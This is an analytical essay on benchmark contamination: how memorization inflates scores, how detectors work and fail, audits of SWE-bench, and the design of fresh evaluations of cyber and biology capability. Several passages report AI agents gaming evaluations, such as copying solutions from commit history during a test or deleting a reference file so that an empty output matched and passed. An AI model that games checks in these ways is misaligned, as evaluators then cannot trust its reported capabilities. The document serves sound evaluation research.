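A model that has seen a question before has to remember more to write out a solution than to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of a model that had not seen the test, and they jumped at around 100 copies. But on multiple-choice questions, 12 copies raised the score of Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model by 25 points. The two studies used different subjects and training data, but Bordt's model and the largest MATH model are nearly the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

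The gains in the MATH experiment depended on exact recall. They vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded items did raise a model's score on the originals, but their model was far larger and learned the reworded items during fine-tuning.

Length matters because a model produces an answer one token at a time and can go wrong at each. If it recalls each token with 99% probability, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 1,000-token solution about once in 23,000 attempts. In practice the probability changes along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the chance of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens as

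*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

Here *E* is the uncertainty that remains at every token, *A* is the extra uncertainty at the start, and α describes how quickly that extra uncertainty falls as the solution proceeds. If *E* is above zero, the chance of success falls exponentially with length. After heavy repetition, *E* is close to zero and α can exceed 1. The chance of success then levels off as length increases, because uncertainty about each next token falls faster than the opportunities for error add up, so the model can recite even a long solution.

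The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40. At 316 copies, the same change reduced the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

Prior exposure could still raise scores on long agent tasks, where a model may issue hundreds of commands and respond to what the computer returns. The results above suggest that the inflation should be smaller on these tasks. But it depends on how much the agent must remember to pass, which may be very little even when the task takes a person many hours. An agent that remembers which flaw to exploit can work out the commands and correct its mistakes when one fails, without reciting a solution word for word. The contaminated Qwen model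 gained almost 11 points on problems that take long reasoning, although the answer to remember is often just a number.

Small advantages can also multiply over a long task. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and a leaked hint raises that to 90%. The hint adds 10 points on a single step, but it raises the chance of completing all ten from 11% to 35%, a gain of 24 points. This calculation assumes that the hint helps at every step and that the agent can't retry, so it shows only that scores on longer tasks aren't necessarily less inflated. None of the experiments above tested agents, and Schaeffer and colleagues' longest solutions had fewer than 2,000 tokens. The evidence supports expecting less inflation when a model must recall a long text exactly, but not on agent tasks in general.

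### What carries over to tests of dangerous capabilities

None of these experiments used WMDP, VCT, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench or Cybench. Estimates for those tests have to come from experiments on tests with a similar format, and the factors that raise or lower inflation probably carry over better than the number of points by which scores were inflated.

The closest match is WMDP, whose four-choice questions and answers are public. Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that a few copies of the test in the training data could add several points to a model's score, or considerably more if they appeared late in training. A model that could answer 80% of the questions without having seen them could gain at most 20 points. Gains from training on similar data matter less here, because WMDP measures knowledge.

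VCT's items are private, which makes direct exposure less likely. Its questions also use images, while the experiments above used only text. ProtocolQA's multiple-choice version should behave much like other multiple-choice tests. Its version without answer options and BioLP-bench call for longer answers, but a model can state a correction or an error in a sentence or two, and BioLP-bench's grader doesn't require exact wording, so the protection that Schaeffer and colleagues found for long mathematical solutions probably doesn't apply to these two tests.

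The coding results are the closest evidence for how much prior exposure would raise a Cybench score, but they come from short programs, and some of the gain on MBPP probably reflected real skill. A Cybench challenge can take a person hours, but a model can pass it just by remembering the flag.

A developer could measure the effect of prior exposure by fine-tuning one copy of its model on half of a public benchmark and another copy on unrelated material, then comparing their scores on both halves. This would show how much exposure late in training could raise the score, but not whether the released model had been exposed.

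## Can contamination be detected?

Testers can often show that a model has seen some of a benchmark's items, but no method can show that it has seen none of them. The methods fall into five families, which differ mainly in the access they need. Most of them can detect that a model has seen the items but can't measure how many points it gained as a result.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
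|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Reworded items and source documents |
| Token-probability test | The model's probability for each token, and similar items it has not seen | Exposure that later training has hidden |
| Order test | Token probabilities for long stretches of the test file | Items the model saw singly or in another order |
| Completion probe | Permission to send prompts | Anything the model learned but does not reproduce |
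| Comparison with fresh items | Permission to run the model, and new items of matched difficulty | Gaps smaller than the sampling error |

### How the methods work

In a text-overlap check, the developer searches its training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. No other method finds the leaked document itself. Outsiders can run this check only on models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish their training data. For other models, they can search an archive of the public web, but finding test items there shows only that the developer could have collected them, not that it did.

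Token-probability tests use the fact that training on a text raises the probability a model assigns to it. The simplest, called Loss, averages over all the tokens in an item. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages over only the least probable ones:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁), summed over the tokens *xᵢ* in *E*.

Here *E* is the *k*% of the item's tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, given the tokens before them. For a 50-token question with *k* = 20, the score is the average log-probability of the 10 least likely tokens. Most unfamiliar passages contain a few words that are hard to predict, such as a name or an unusual number. If the model assigns even those words a high probability, the passage may have been in its training data.

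Predictable text also gets a high probability, even if the model hasn't seen it, so the tester needs a comparison. Some tests compare the item with similar items that the model hasn't seen. Others, such as LiRA, compare the model's probabilities with those of a second model. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, but many commercial services don't reveal the probability of text a user supplies.

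An order test, the method of Oren and colleagues, works on the whole benchmark. If the published order of the items is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should find that order no more probable than a shuffled one. The tester computes the probability of the published order and of *S* random shuffles, then counts the shuffles that are at least as probable as the published order. If there are *b* of them, the chance of so extreme a result from a clean model is at most

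*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *S*).

With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. This test needs no unseen items for comparison, and its false-alarm rate is known. But it can't detect items that reached the model one at a time from forum posts. It can also give a false alarm if the benchmark's makers sorted the items by topic or difficulty, because the published order would then be more natural than a shuffled one.

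In a completion probe, the tester gives the model part of an item, or just its name, and asks for the rest. This works on closed models. Reproducing a long, arbitrary passage word for word is strong evidence of exposure, while a correct short answer may just show that the model can solve the problem.

Comparing scores on existing items with scores on fresh ones measures inflation directly, as GSM1k did with new arithmetic problems. An easier method is to alter the existing items. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model delete parts of each question, reword it and add irrelevant text. Another copy then answered from the damaged versions. Damaged questions should not produce better scores than questions passed on unchanged, so Song and colleagues interpret a consistent gain as a sign that fragments of the question triggered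 the model's memory of it.

They report such gains for several models, but they used only 100 questions. Suppose the damage turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. The score rises by 6 points, but the standard error of that change is √(12 + 6) ≈ 4 points, so chance could explain it. Seeing several rewrites of one question might also help a model for reasons unrelated to contamination, such as drawing attention to different details.

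### Reinforcement learning can hide the evidence

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors on deliberate leaks. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from each of six difficult mathematics and science benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model, and kept the other half out of training. The leak raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%.

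The researchers then applied the detectors to eight of the model's own responses to each question, because an outsider would not have the worked answers from training. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where guessing gives 50%.

Next they briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Every detector in the table became less accurate, even when this training used only clean questions.

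| | After the leak | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (AUROC) | 89% | 80% |
| Min-K% (AUROC) | 75% | 61% |
| Loss (AUROC) | 75% | 61% |
| Max-K% (AUROC) | 70% | 52% |
| Average benchmark score | 47.2% | 45.6% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the score inflation less than it reduced the evidence of contamination. The contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning, which scored 40.5%. The paper reports a gap of 7.1 points because it uses a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. In a longer run of 156 steps, the detection methods Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% fell to near chance. Developers of advanced reasoning models often train for many more steps than that.

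The result appears to come from clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can move the model. When the researchers removed clipping, the AUROC of the Loss detector fell by 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. The model then becomes about as confident in its answers to unseen questions as to seen ones, which removes the difference the detectors rely on. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

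A leak at the end of training was even harder to detect. The researchers fine-tuned four models that already reasoned at length, using only leaked questions with worked reasoning. The average score of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48% to 60%. LiRA, the best detector in the earlier experiment, reached an AUROC of only 52% to 66% across the four models. Training had raised the models' confidence about as much on similar unseen questions as on the leaked ones.

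Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. The model then practises on them and receives rewards, but never reads a worked answer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared leaks through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Qwen2-7B. It found that fine-tuning left a far stronger trace, while reinforcement learning left little for probability-based tests to detect. Leaks during reinforcement learning may also inflate scores less. In the fragility experiments, adding test questions only at that stage made no significant difference to scores, though the runs were short.

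Researchers are developing detectors for contamination that occurs during reinforcement learning post-training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces one, and a set of planted leaks for testing others. *LaRA* (2026) looks for layer-by-layer differences in the model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights.

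### Why a negative result does not clear a model

A detector may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a leak that is really there. Suppose that a share *e* of the items leaked, and that a detector's average score is *d* standard deviations higher on seen items than on unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester needs roughly

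*n* ≈ (2.49 / (*e* × *d*))²

items. If *d* is 0.4 and the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 61%, the same as for Min-K% after reinforcement learning in the table above. The tester would then need about 40 items if the whole benchmark had leaked, 155 if half had, and 3,900 if a tenth had. WMDP, with several thousand questions, is roughly the size needed for the last case. With the 40 challenges in Cybench, the tester could expect to detect only a leak of nearly everything.

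The formula also makes the fragility result slightly less serious, because a detector that does poorly on single questions can still reveal a leak across a large benchmark, where small differences add up. If *d* is zero, however, no number of questions will help. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. The sample sizes it recommended failed in all nine experiments where they could check them properly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

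The calculation needs unseen items that closely resemble the seen ones, and these are hard to get. In six of Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier could separate them by wording alone, without using the model under test, so a detector might have been responding to the type of text rather than to whether the model had seen it. Such a mismatch can cause both false alarms and missed leaks. Shihab and colleagues cite Zarzecki and colleagues' study of 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

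Detection methods can miss leaks. A completion probe, for example, finds nothing if the model refuses to recite text or learned the answer from a paraphrase. Angulo and colleagues therefore consider "unknown" the truthful entry in many exposure reports for closed models. A report that finds no leak would be more useful if it also stated the smallest leak the test could have detected.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

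OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to improve on an earlier set of software-repair tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the work was part of its safety framework, which then counted the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of "Medium" risk from model autonomy. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check whether the model's change works.

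By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, and published the results on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

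They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the task didn't specify. One task, for example, could be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other problems. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that knew only the task descriptions might score at most about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

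This made successes on the flawed tasks suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned that from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, so this is better evidence that source material leaked into its training data than that the test item did.

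OpenAI then ran completion probes on GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit whatever the target model had memorized, and it adapted its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much each response revealed. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix, a second judge model checked that it had not revealed too much to the target.

All three models reproduced the official repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the repair when given little more than a task's identifier.

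These probes are convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points that added. The 31 unlikely successes make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them through exposure, they added about 6 points to its score. Exposure may also have helped on other tasks. The flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting good solutions, so a single score combined both errors. Models that remembered the official repair also had an advantage on the tasks where the description was not enough. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

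### The replacement fails too

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks drawn from public and private code. OpenAI's probes had found some contamination there, but less often and in milder forms, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark). Some tests were too strict or too weak, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.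 In one task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space, but the hidden test required two.

OpenAI said it withdrew support because of broken tasks, not contamination, but it is unclear from its figures how models passed some of those tasks. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of tasks had no confirmed faults, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete repairs through. To pass the other 5% or so, the model would have had to guess an unstated requirement, know it already or find it during the test.

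The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution during the test from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

### The fresh-public gap as a statistical test

A comparison with fresh items can estimate how many points contamination added, which the SWE-bench audits could not. But both scores are subject to chance, because each set contains only some of the items its authors could have written. If a model scores *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is

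SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. For a score of 30% on 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.072, so the margin is about 14 points either way. The model's underlying success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%.

The fresh-public gap has a larger error than either score, because it contains the error of both:

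SE(gap) = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *n*₁ describe the public set and *p*₂ and *n*₂ the fresh one. If the gap is more than 1.96 times this error, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. To plan a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items in each set. For scores of 55% and 45%, that is 7.84 × 0.495/0.01, or about 390. Halving the gap to 5 points raises the requirement to nearly 1,600, while a 20-point gap needs only about 95.

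Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller. Suppose 16 of Cybench's 40 flags leaked to a model that could solve half of such challenges without them. If it remembers them all, its expected score rises from 50% to 70%. An evaluator who compared that score with the model's score on 40 fresh challenges would miss the 20-point gap about half the time. Writing more fresh challenges would help, but because the public set has only 40, the gap would have to be about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection even with unlimited fresh challenges.

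Running each challenge several times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the set of challenges more varied. Near-duplicates add little variety, so ten versions of one challenge should not count as ten independent items.

Evaluators should therefore report the gap with its margin of error. A measured gap of 5 points, plus or minus 22, could reflect no inflation or a great deal of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

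### How unmatched difficulty imitates a gap

The calculation tests whether the model does better on the public set, but it can't identify the cause. If the fresh items are harder, an uncontaminated model might score 60% on the public set and 50% on the fresh one. A larger sample would only make that 10-point gap look more convincing. If the fresh items are easier, they can hide real inflation in the public score.

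Broken items can also create a gap that looks like contamination. If a clean model can solve 80% of the tasks in both sets, but 30% of the fresh tasks reject every correct solution, it will score 0.7 × 80% = 56% on the fresh set, a gap of 24 points. SWE-bench Pro shows that this danger is realistic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on it and between 64 and 84 on other tests. An evaluator who used SWE-bench Pro as the clean comparison might have blamed the difference on contamination of the other tests.

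One remedy is to give both sets to a reference model that is too old to have seen either, then subtract its gap in scores from that of the model under test. If the reference model scores 8 points lower on the fresh set and the new model scores 15 points lower, about 7 points remain unexplained. This works only if the reference model is capable enough, because a model that fails nearly every task in both sets will show almost no gap, even if one set is much harder. For difficult hacking or laboratory tasks, the models old enough to have seen neither set may all be too weak, in which case the evaluator will have to compare the two sets by how well human experts do on them.

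## How are fresh, automatically graded tasks made?

To make a fresh task, a test maker chooses which step of a harmful act to measure, writes a problem that requires that step, checks that the problem is new and builds an automatic grader. Experts then solve the task, which exposes its faults and shows how well people do. The test maker also has to seal the test environment so that a model can't find the answer in it. Developers keep most of these tasks private, so outsiders depend largely on the makers' descriptions of how carefully they worked.

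### Choosing the step to measure

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues recommend starting an evaluation's design from the decision the result will inform. They worked at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which makes security tests. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries mostly about insiders, meaning developers who already work there.

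That concern rules out several possible tests. Insiders can already program and know the network, so the official would learn little from testing whether the model can write ordinary code or research the target from outside. Insiders probably don't know how to move from one computer to the next inside the network while keeping the ability to run malicious code. The official could set the threshold at the model's code spreading this way and causing damage in 10% of attempts. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute does more harm once the results are in.

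Google DeepMind used a similar method on a larger scale. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. They used breach records and experts' cost estimates to find the steps that cost attackers most. They then picked 50 challenges to test those steps, all from a library that Pattern Labs had withheld from the public. The challenges count as fresh because they were unreleased, although they weren't written for this test.

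In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both warm-ups, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Sorting the tasks by skill shows where a model might help an attacker. Gemini solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection but only 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. But the groups are small. The four published percentages fit 6 successes in 15, 3 in 10, 1 in 9 and 1 in 16, which add up to 11 in 50. If those are the real counts, one more success would have doubled the score on exploiting flaws.

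### Writing a protocol question

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss included a new biology test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory that were not available online (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). If a protocol drew on a publication, its author had to change several steps significantly.

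For each protocol, the scientist who submitted it imagined someone performing a step wrongly, described how the experiment would turn out, and asked what had gone wrong. The errors concern physical technique that written methods often leave out, such as how to break up a tissue sample. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after quality checks, with three questions each.

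The same method works for an entirely harmless protocol. Suppose a chemist wants to know how much blue dye a fizzy drink contains. She uses a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs. Her own unpublished protocol runs roughly as follows:

1. Make five dye solutions of known strength.
2. Measure each one and plot the readings as a line.
3. Stir the drink until it is flat.
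4. Fill a small glass cell with the drink and take three readings.
5. Use the line to convert the average reading into an amount of dye.

To plant an error, she removes step 3 and changes step 4 to "open the bottle, fill the cell at once and take three readings". Bubbles will cling to the glass and scatter light, which the instrument records as extra absorption. She tells the model that the five known solutions gave steady readings that fell on a straight line, but the drink's readings jumped around and were too high. The model must propose one change to the procedure that would fix the problem.

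### Where new tasks come from

The chemist's question is new because its author drew on unpublished experience. Irregular also relies on newly written tasks and says it develops most of its challenges in-house. A model can't have memorized such a task if the task stays private, but it may have practised on many like it. OpenAI gave gpt-oss this kind of practice on purpose. To test the model's full ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues had another model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then fine-tuned gpt-oss to spot them. However, a developer that included such exercises in ordinary training might produce a model that is good at spotting planted errors but less good at explaining real failures.

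A second approach is to write questions from documents published after the model's training cutoff, much as Cybench draws on recent competitions. Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, suggest doing this with medical guidelines whenever a new edition appears. Most of a revised guideline repeats the old one, however, so only the changed recommendations are new. An agent with web access can also look up the document.

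Lundin and colleagues' main method uses a program to generate question variants from the World Health Organization's handbook on childhood illness. A doctor mapped more than 300 links between symptoms, conditions, treatments and follow-up visits, because automatic tools could not read the handbook's flowcharts reliably. The program turns these links into four-choice questions, varying the wording, the child's age and the wrong options. In one test of 432 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each scored 72%, and the much smaller MedGemma-4B scored 51%.

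Varying questions this way makes memorizing them less useful, but a model that has learned the handbook can still answer them. That matters if the test is meant to measure clinical reasoning. Accuracy also varied between wordings of the same type of question, so two question sets from the same program may not be equally hard.

Changing the names or numbers in a hacking challenge may leave the solution the same. Gekker and colleagues warn that models can often recognise a challenge despite such randomisation, so testers have to check how much it changes the work involved. Inspect Cyber, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, makes versions of a challenge with different prompts or different tools for the agent. These versions help testers measure how much the setup affects the score, but the underlying challenge stays the same.

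The fourth approach is to rewrite real cases. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), 34 of the 80 coding tasks come from actual changes to open-source software. The test makers turned each case into a short, casual request, like one a colleague might send, and left out the cause of the problem and the original repair. An agent that searches the web for the wording of the request won't find the original discussion. But a model may have learned the repair from the public code, or the flaw behind a security task from a published analysis. Tencent also published the tasks, tests and solutions in July 2026, so later models may have trained on them.

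| Source of novelty | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New authorship from unpublished material | The item, while it stays private; the source document | The familiar pattern; answers left in the test environment |
| Sources later than the cutoff | The item and its source; the outcome, if that also came later | The familiar pattern; web searches during the test |
| Programs that generate variants | Exact copies of the item | The source document; the pattern built into the program |
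| Rewriting of real cases | Searches for the original wording | The original case and its known outcome; looking up the solution during the test |

Having experts write every task from scratch gives the best protection against tasks leaking into training data, but it is expensive. A generator takes a great deal of expert time to build but can then produce new questions with little extra work, so it suits tests of knowledge.

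### Checking that a task is new

Gekker and colleagues consider a new task different enough from one in the training data if connecting the two would be harder than solving the new task directly. They admit that testers can seldom establish this in practice, but say they can at least search for the task's text and ideas, then probe the model.

Gekker and colleagues describe a case, first reported by Abramovich and colleagues, in which a model had to extract a flag from a file. In a single response, the model wrote a command and the output it expected, which included the correct flag. It had not yet opened the file, so the flag must have come from memory. One useful way to test for such memorization is to ask for the answer without providing the file, server or protocol that should contain it.

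A search for the chemist's sentences in the dye question should find nothing, but a search for the idea behind them will probably find published methods that begin by removing gas from soft drinks. If she withholds the protocol and asks why a fizzy drink might give high, unsteady readings, a good model will probably suggest bubbles. It can do so from general knowledge of chemistry, so this answer doesn't show that her question leaked.

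She can still find out whether the model is reading the protocol by writing a second version with the same symptoms but a different cause. In it, someone stirs the drink until it is flat, then chills it, and moisture from the air fogs the outside of the cold glass cell. A model that proposes removing the gas out of habit will get the first version right but the second one wrong.

These checks can leak the task if the tester pastes it into a public search engine or chatbot. The tester can reduce this risk by searching for short fragments, and by probing only models that run on their own computers or whose provider has agreed not to keep the prompts.

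### Building the grader

The five common types of automatic grader make different mistakes.

| Grader | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string | A model that finds the flag by a shortcut or remembers it | A model that breaks in but never displays the flag | Use a new random flag for each run; have experts look for shortcuts |
| Exact answer | A lucky guess | A second correct answer, or a different way of writing the first | Have experts answer without seeing the key |
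| Hidden tests | Work that is wrong where the tests don't look | Work that lacks a detail the task never mentioned | Run good solutions by other people, and deliberately bad ones |
| Check on a system's state | The right result by the wrong means | An acceptable result in an unexpected form | Run the check on an untouched system; read transcripts |
| Model grader with a rubric | A vague answer, or a long list of guesses | A correct answer missing from the rubric | Have experts mark a sample without seeing the grader's marks |

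**Secret strings** are the most dependable method of automatic grading. Irregular hides an unguessable flag in the test environment, usually a string of random hexadecimal characters. Sixteen such characters allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. A run passes if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text. The model doesn't have to recognise the flag, which prevents some wrongful failures. But a pass shows only that the model reached the flag. If there is an easier route to it than the intended one, a pass is weak evidence of the intended skill.

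A flag also doesn't record partial success, so Irregular adds other markers to its FrontierCyber tests. In one test, the model controls only a phone's web browser, which should be unable to detect what else is on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name on the phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never completes the attack.

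**Exact answers** are easy to check by program, but the answer key can be wrong or incomplete. In one of Lundin and colleagues' published examples, the question is what a child with convulsions most likely has. The key marks "Very Severe Disease" as correct and "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease" as wrong, although anyone with the first condition also fits the second description as worded. A doctor had reviewed all 432 questions. Such a flaw is especially troublesome in a generator because the rule that selects the incorrect options can repeat it in many questions.

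**Hidden tests** run a model's code and check what it does. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* accepts a task only if the untouched starting files score at most 0.3 and a reference solution earns full marks. The first check catches tests that reward doing nothing, and the second catches impossible tasks. Neither shows that the tests accept every good solution. Tencent deliberately leaves details out of its requests and expects the agent to infer them, so its tests could reject good solutions, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench's hidden tests. It would help to have an engineer who hasn't seen the tests solve each task from the request alone.

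**Checks on a system's state** test what the agent has changed, such as whether a file has the right contents. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task that required output matching a certain file. The agent deleted the file and produced no output, and the grader gave it an almost perfect score because the empty output matched the missing file. The tester could have prevented this by keeping the reference copy where the agent couldn't alter it.

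**Model graders** are needed when a good answer can take many forms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tasks in which a model writes a whole laboratory protocol. Two grading models score the result on a 10-point scale, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory, which is a better check than asking more experts, because experts and grading models may share the same mistaken idea of what works.

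For the dye question, the chemist needs a model grader. Her rubric accepts any single change that removes the gas before the readings. She tests the grader on several answers whose marks she already knows. "Leave the bottle open overnight" should pass. "Take more readings and average them" should fail, because bubbles push every reading upwards and averaging won't correct that. An answer that lists five possible fixes should also fail, even if one is right, because the question asks for one change.

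Another answer might be to draw the drink through a vacuum filter. The chemist might have told the grader to reject filtering because she associates it with removing solids. But the vacuum also draws out gas, so the method would probably work. If a second chemist independently marks a sample of answers, the disagreement will reveal the gap in the rubric.

That sample also allows an estimate of how much grading errors distort the score. If *t* is the share of answers that are truly correct, *f* is the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and *g* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

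score = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*g*.

Suppose the grader fails 10% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. A weak model that gets 5% of questions right will score about 9%, nearly double its true rate. A strong model that gets 95% right will score about 86%. So wrongful passes matter most when a capability is rare, and wrongful failures matter most when it is common. The tester can reverse the calculation with

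*t* = (score − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*).

This works only if the error rates hold for the model being tested. A stronger model may write more convincing wrong answers, or find correct ones that the rubric's author didn't foresee, so experts should grade a new sample of answers for each model.

### Having experts take the test

Experts who attempt a task without seeing the answer often find problems that its author missed. A second chemist might suggest that the drink came straight from a fridge and fogged the glass, which would explain the readings just as well as bubbles. The author would then add to the task description that everything was at room temperature. She should also run both versions of the protocol in the laboratory to confirm that the error produces the readings she describes.

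Experts' scores also give a standard for judging the model, but "expert level" can mean several things. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues gave one question from each protocol to 12 scientists with PhDs and used the 80th percentile as the standard. With only 12 people, that figure depends on the two or three best scorers. On OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the 80th percentile was 54%. Another unpublished set, written with the company Gryphon Scientific, is a multiple-choice test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. For that test, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, which gave a score of 80%. A consensus usually beats a typical individual, so this standard is probably higher than an average score.

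The choice of test and standard may explain some apparently conflicting results from 2025. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss remained below the expert standard at debugging protocols, even after training on planted errors. On TroubleshootingBench, though, it did significantly better than the other open-weight models they tested. AISI reported that the best models were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The two groups tested different models with different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows whether models in general had reached expert level.

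Test makers should investigate low expert scores, because they can come from unclear questions or wrong answer keys as well as from hard questions. On AISI's private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025, models had exceeded these baselines by up to 60%. AISI designed the questions to be hard, which may explain the specialists' low scores. But if several experts independently give the same "wrong" answer, the test maker should recheck the key before marking it wrong.

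Makers of hacking tests often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Times from public competitions can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues point out that some code-breaking challenges have solutions that are easy to find and take hours only because a computer has to try many keys.

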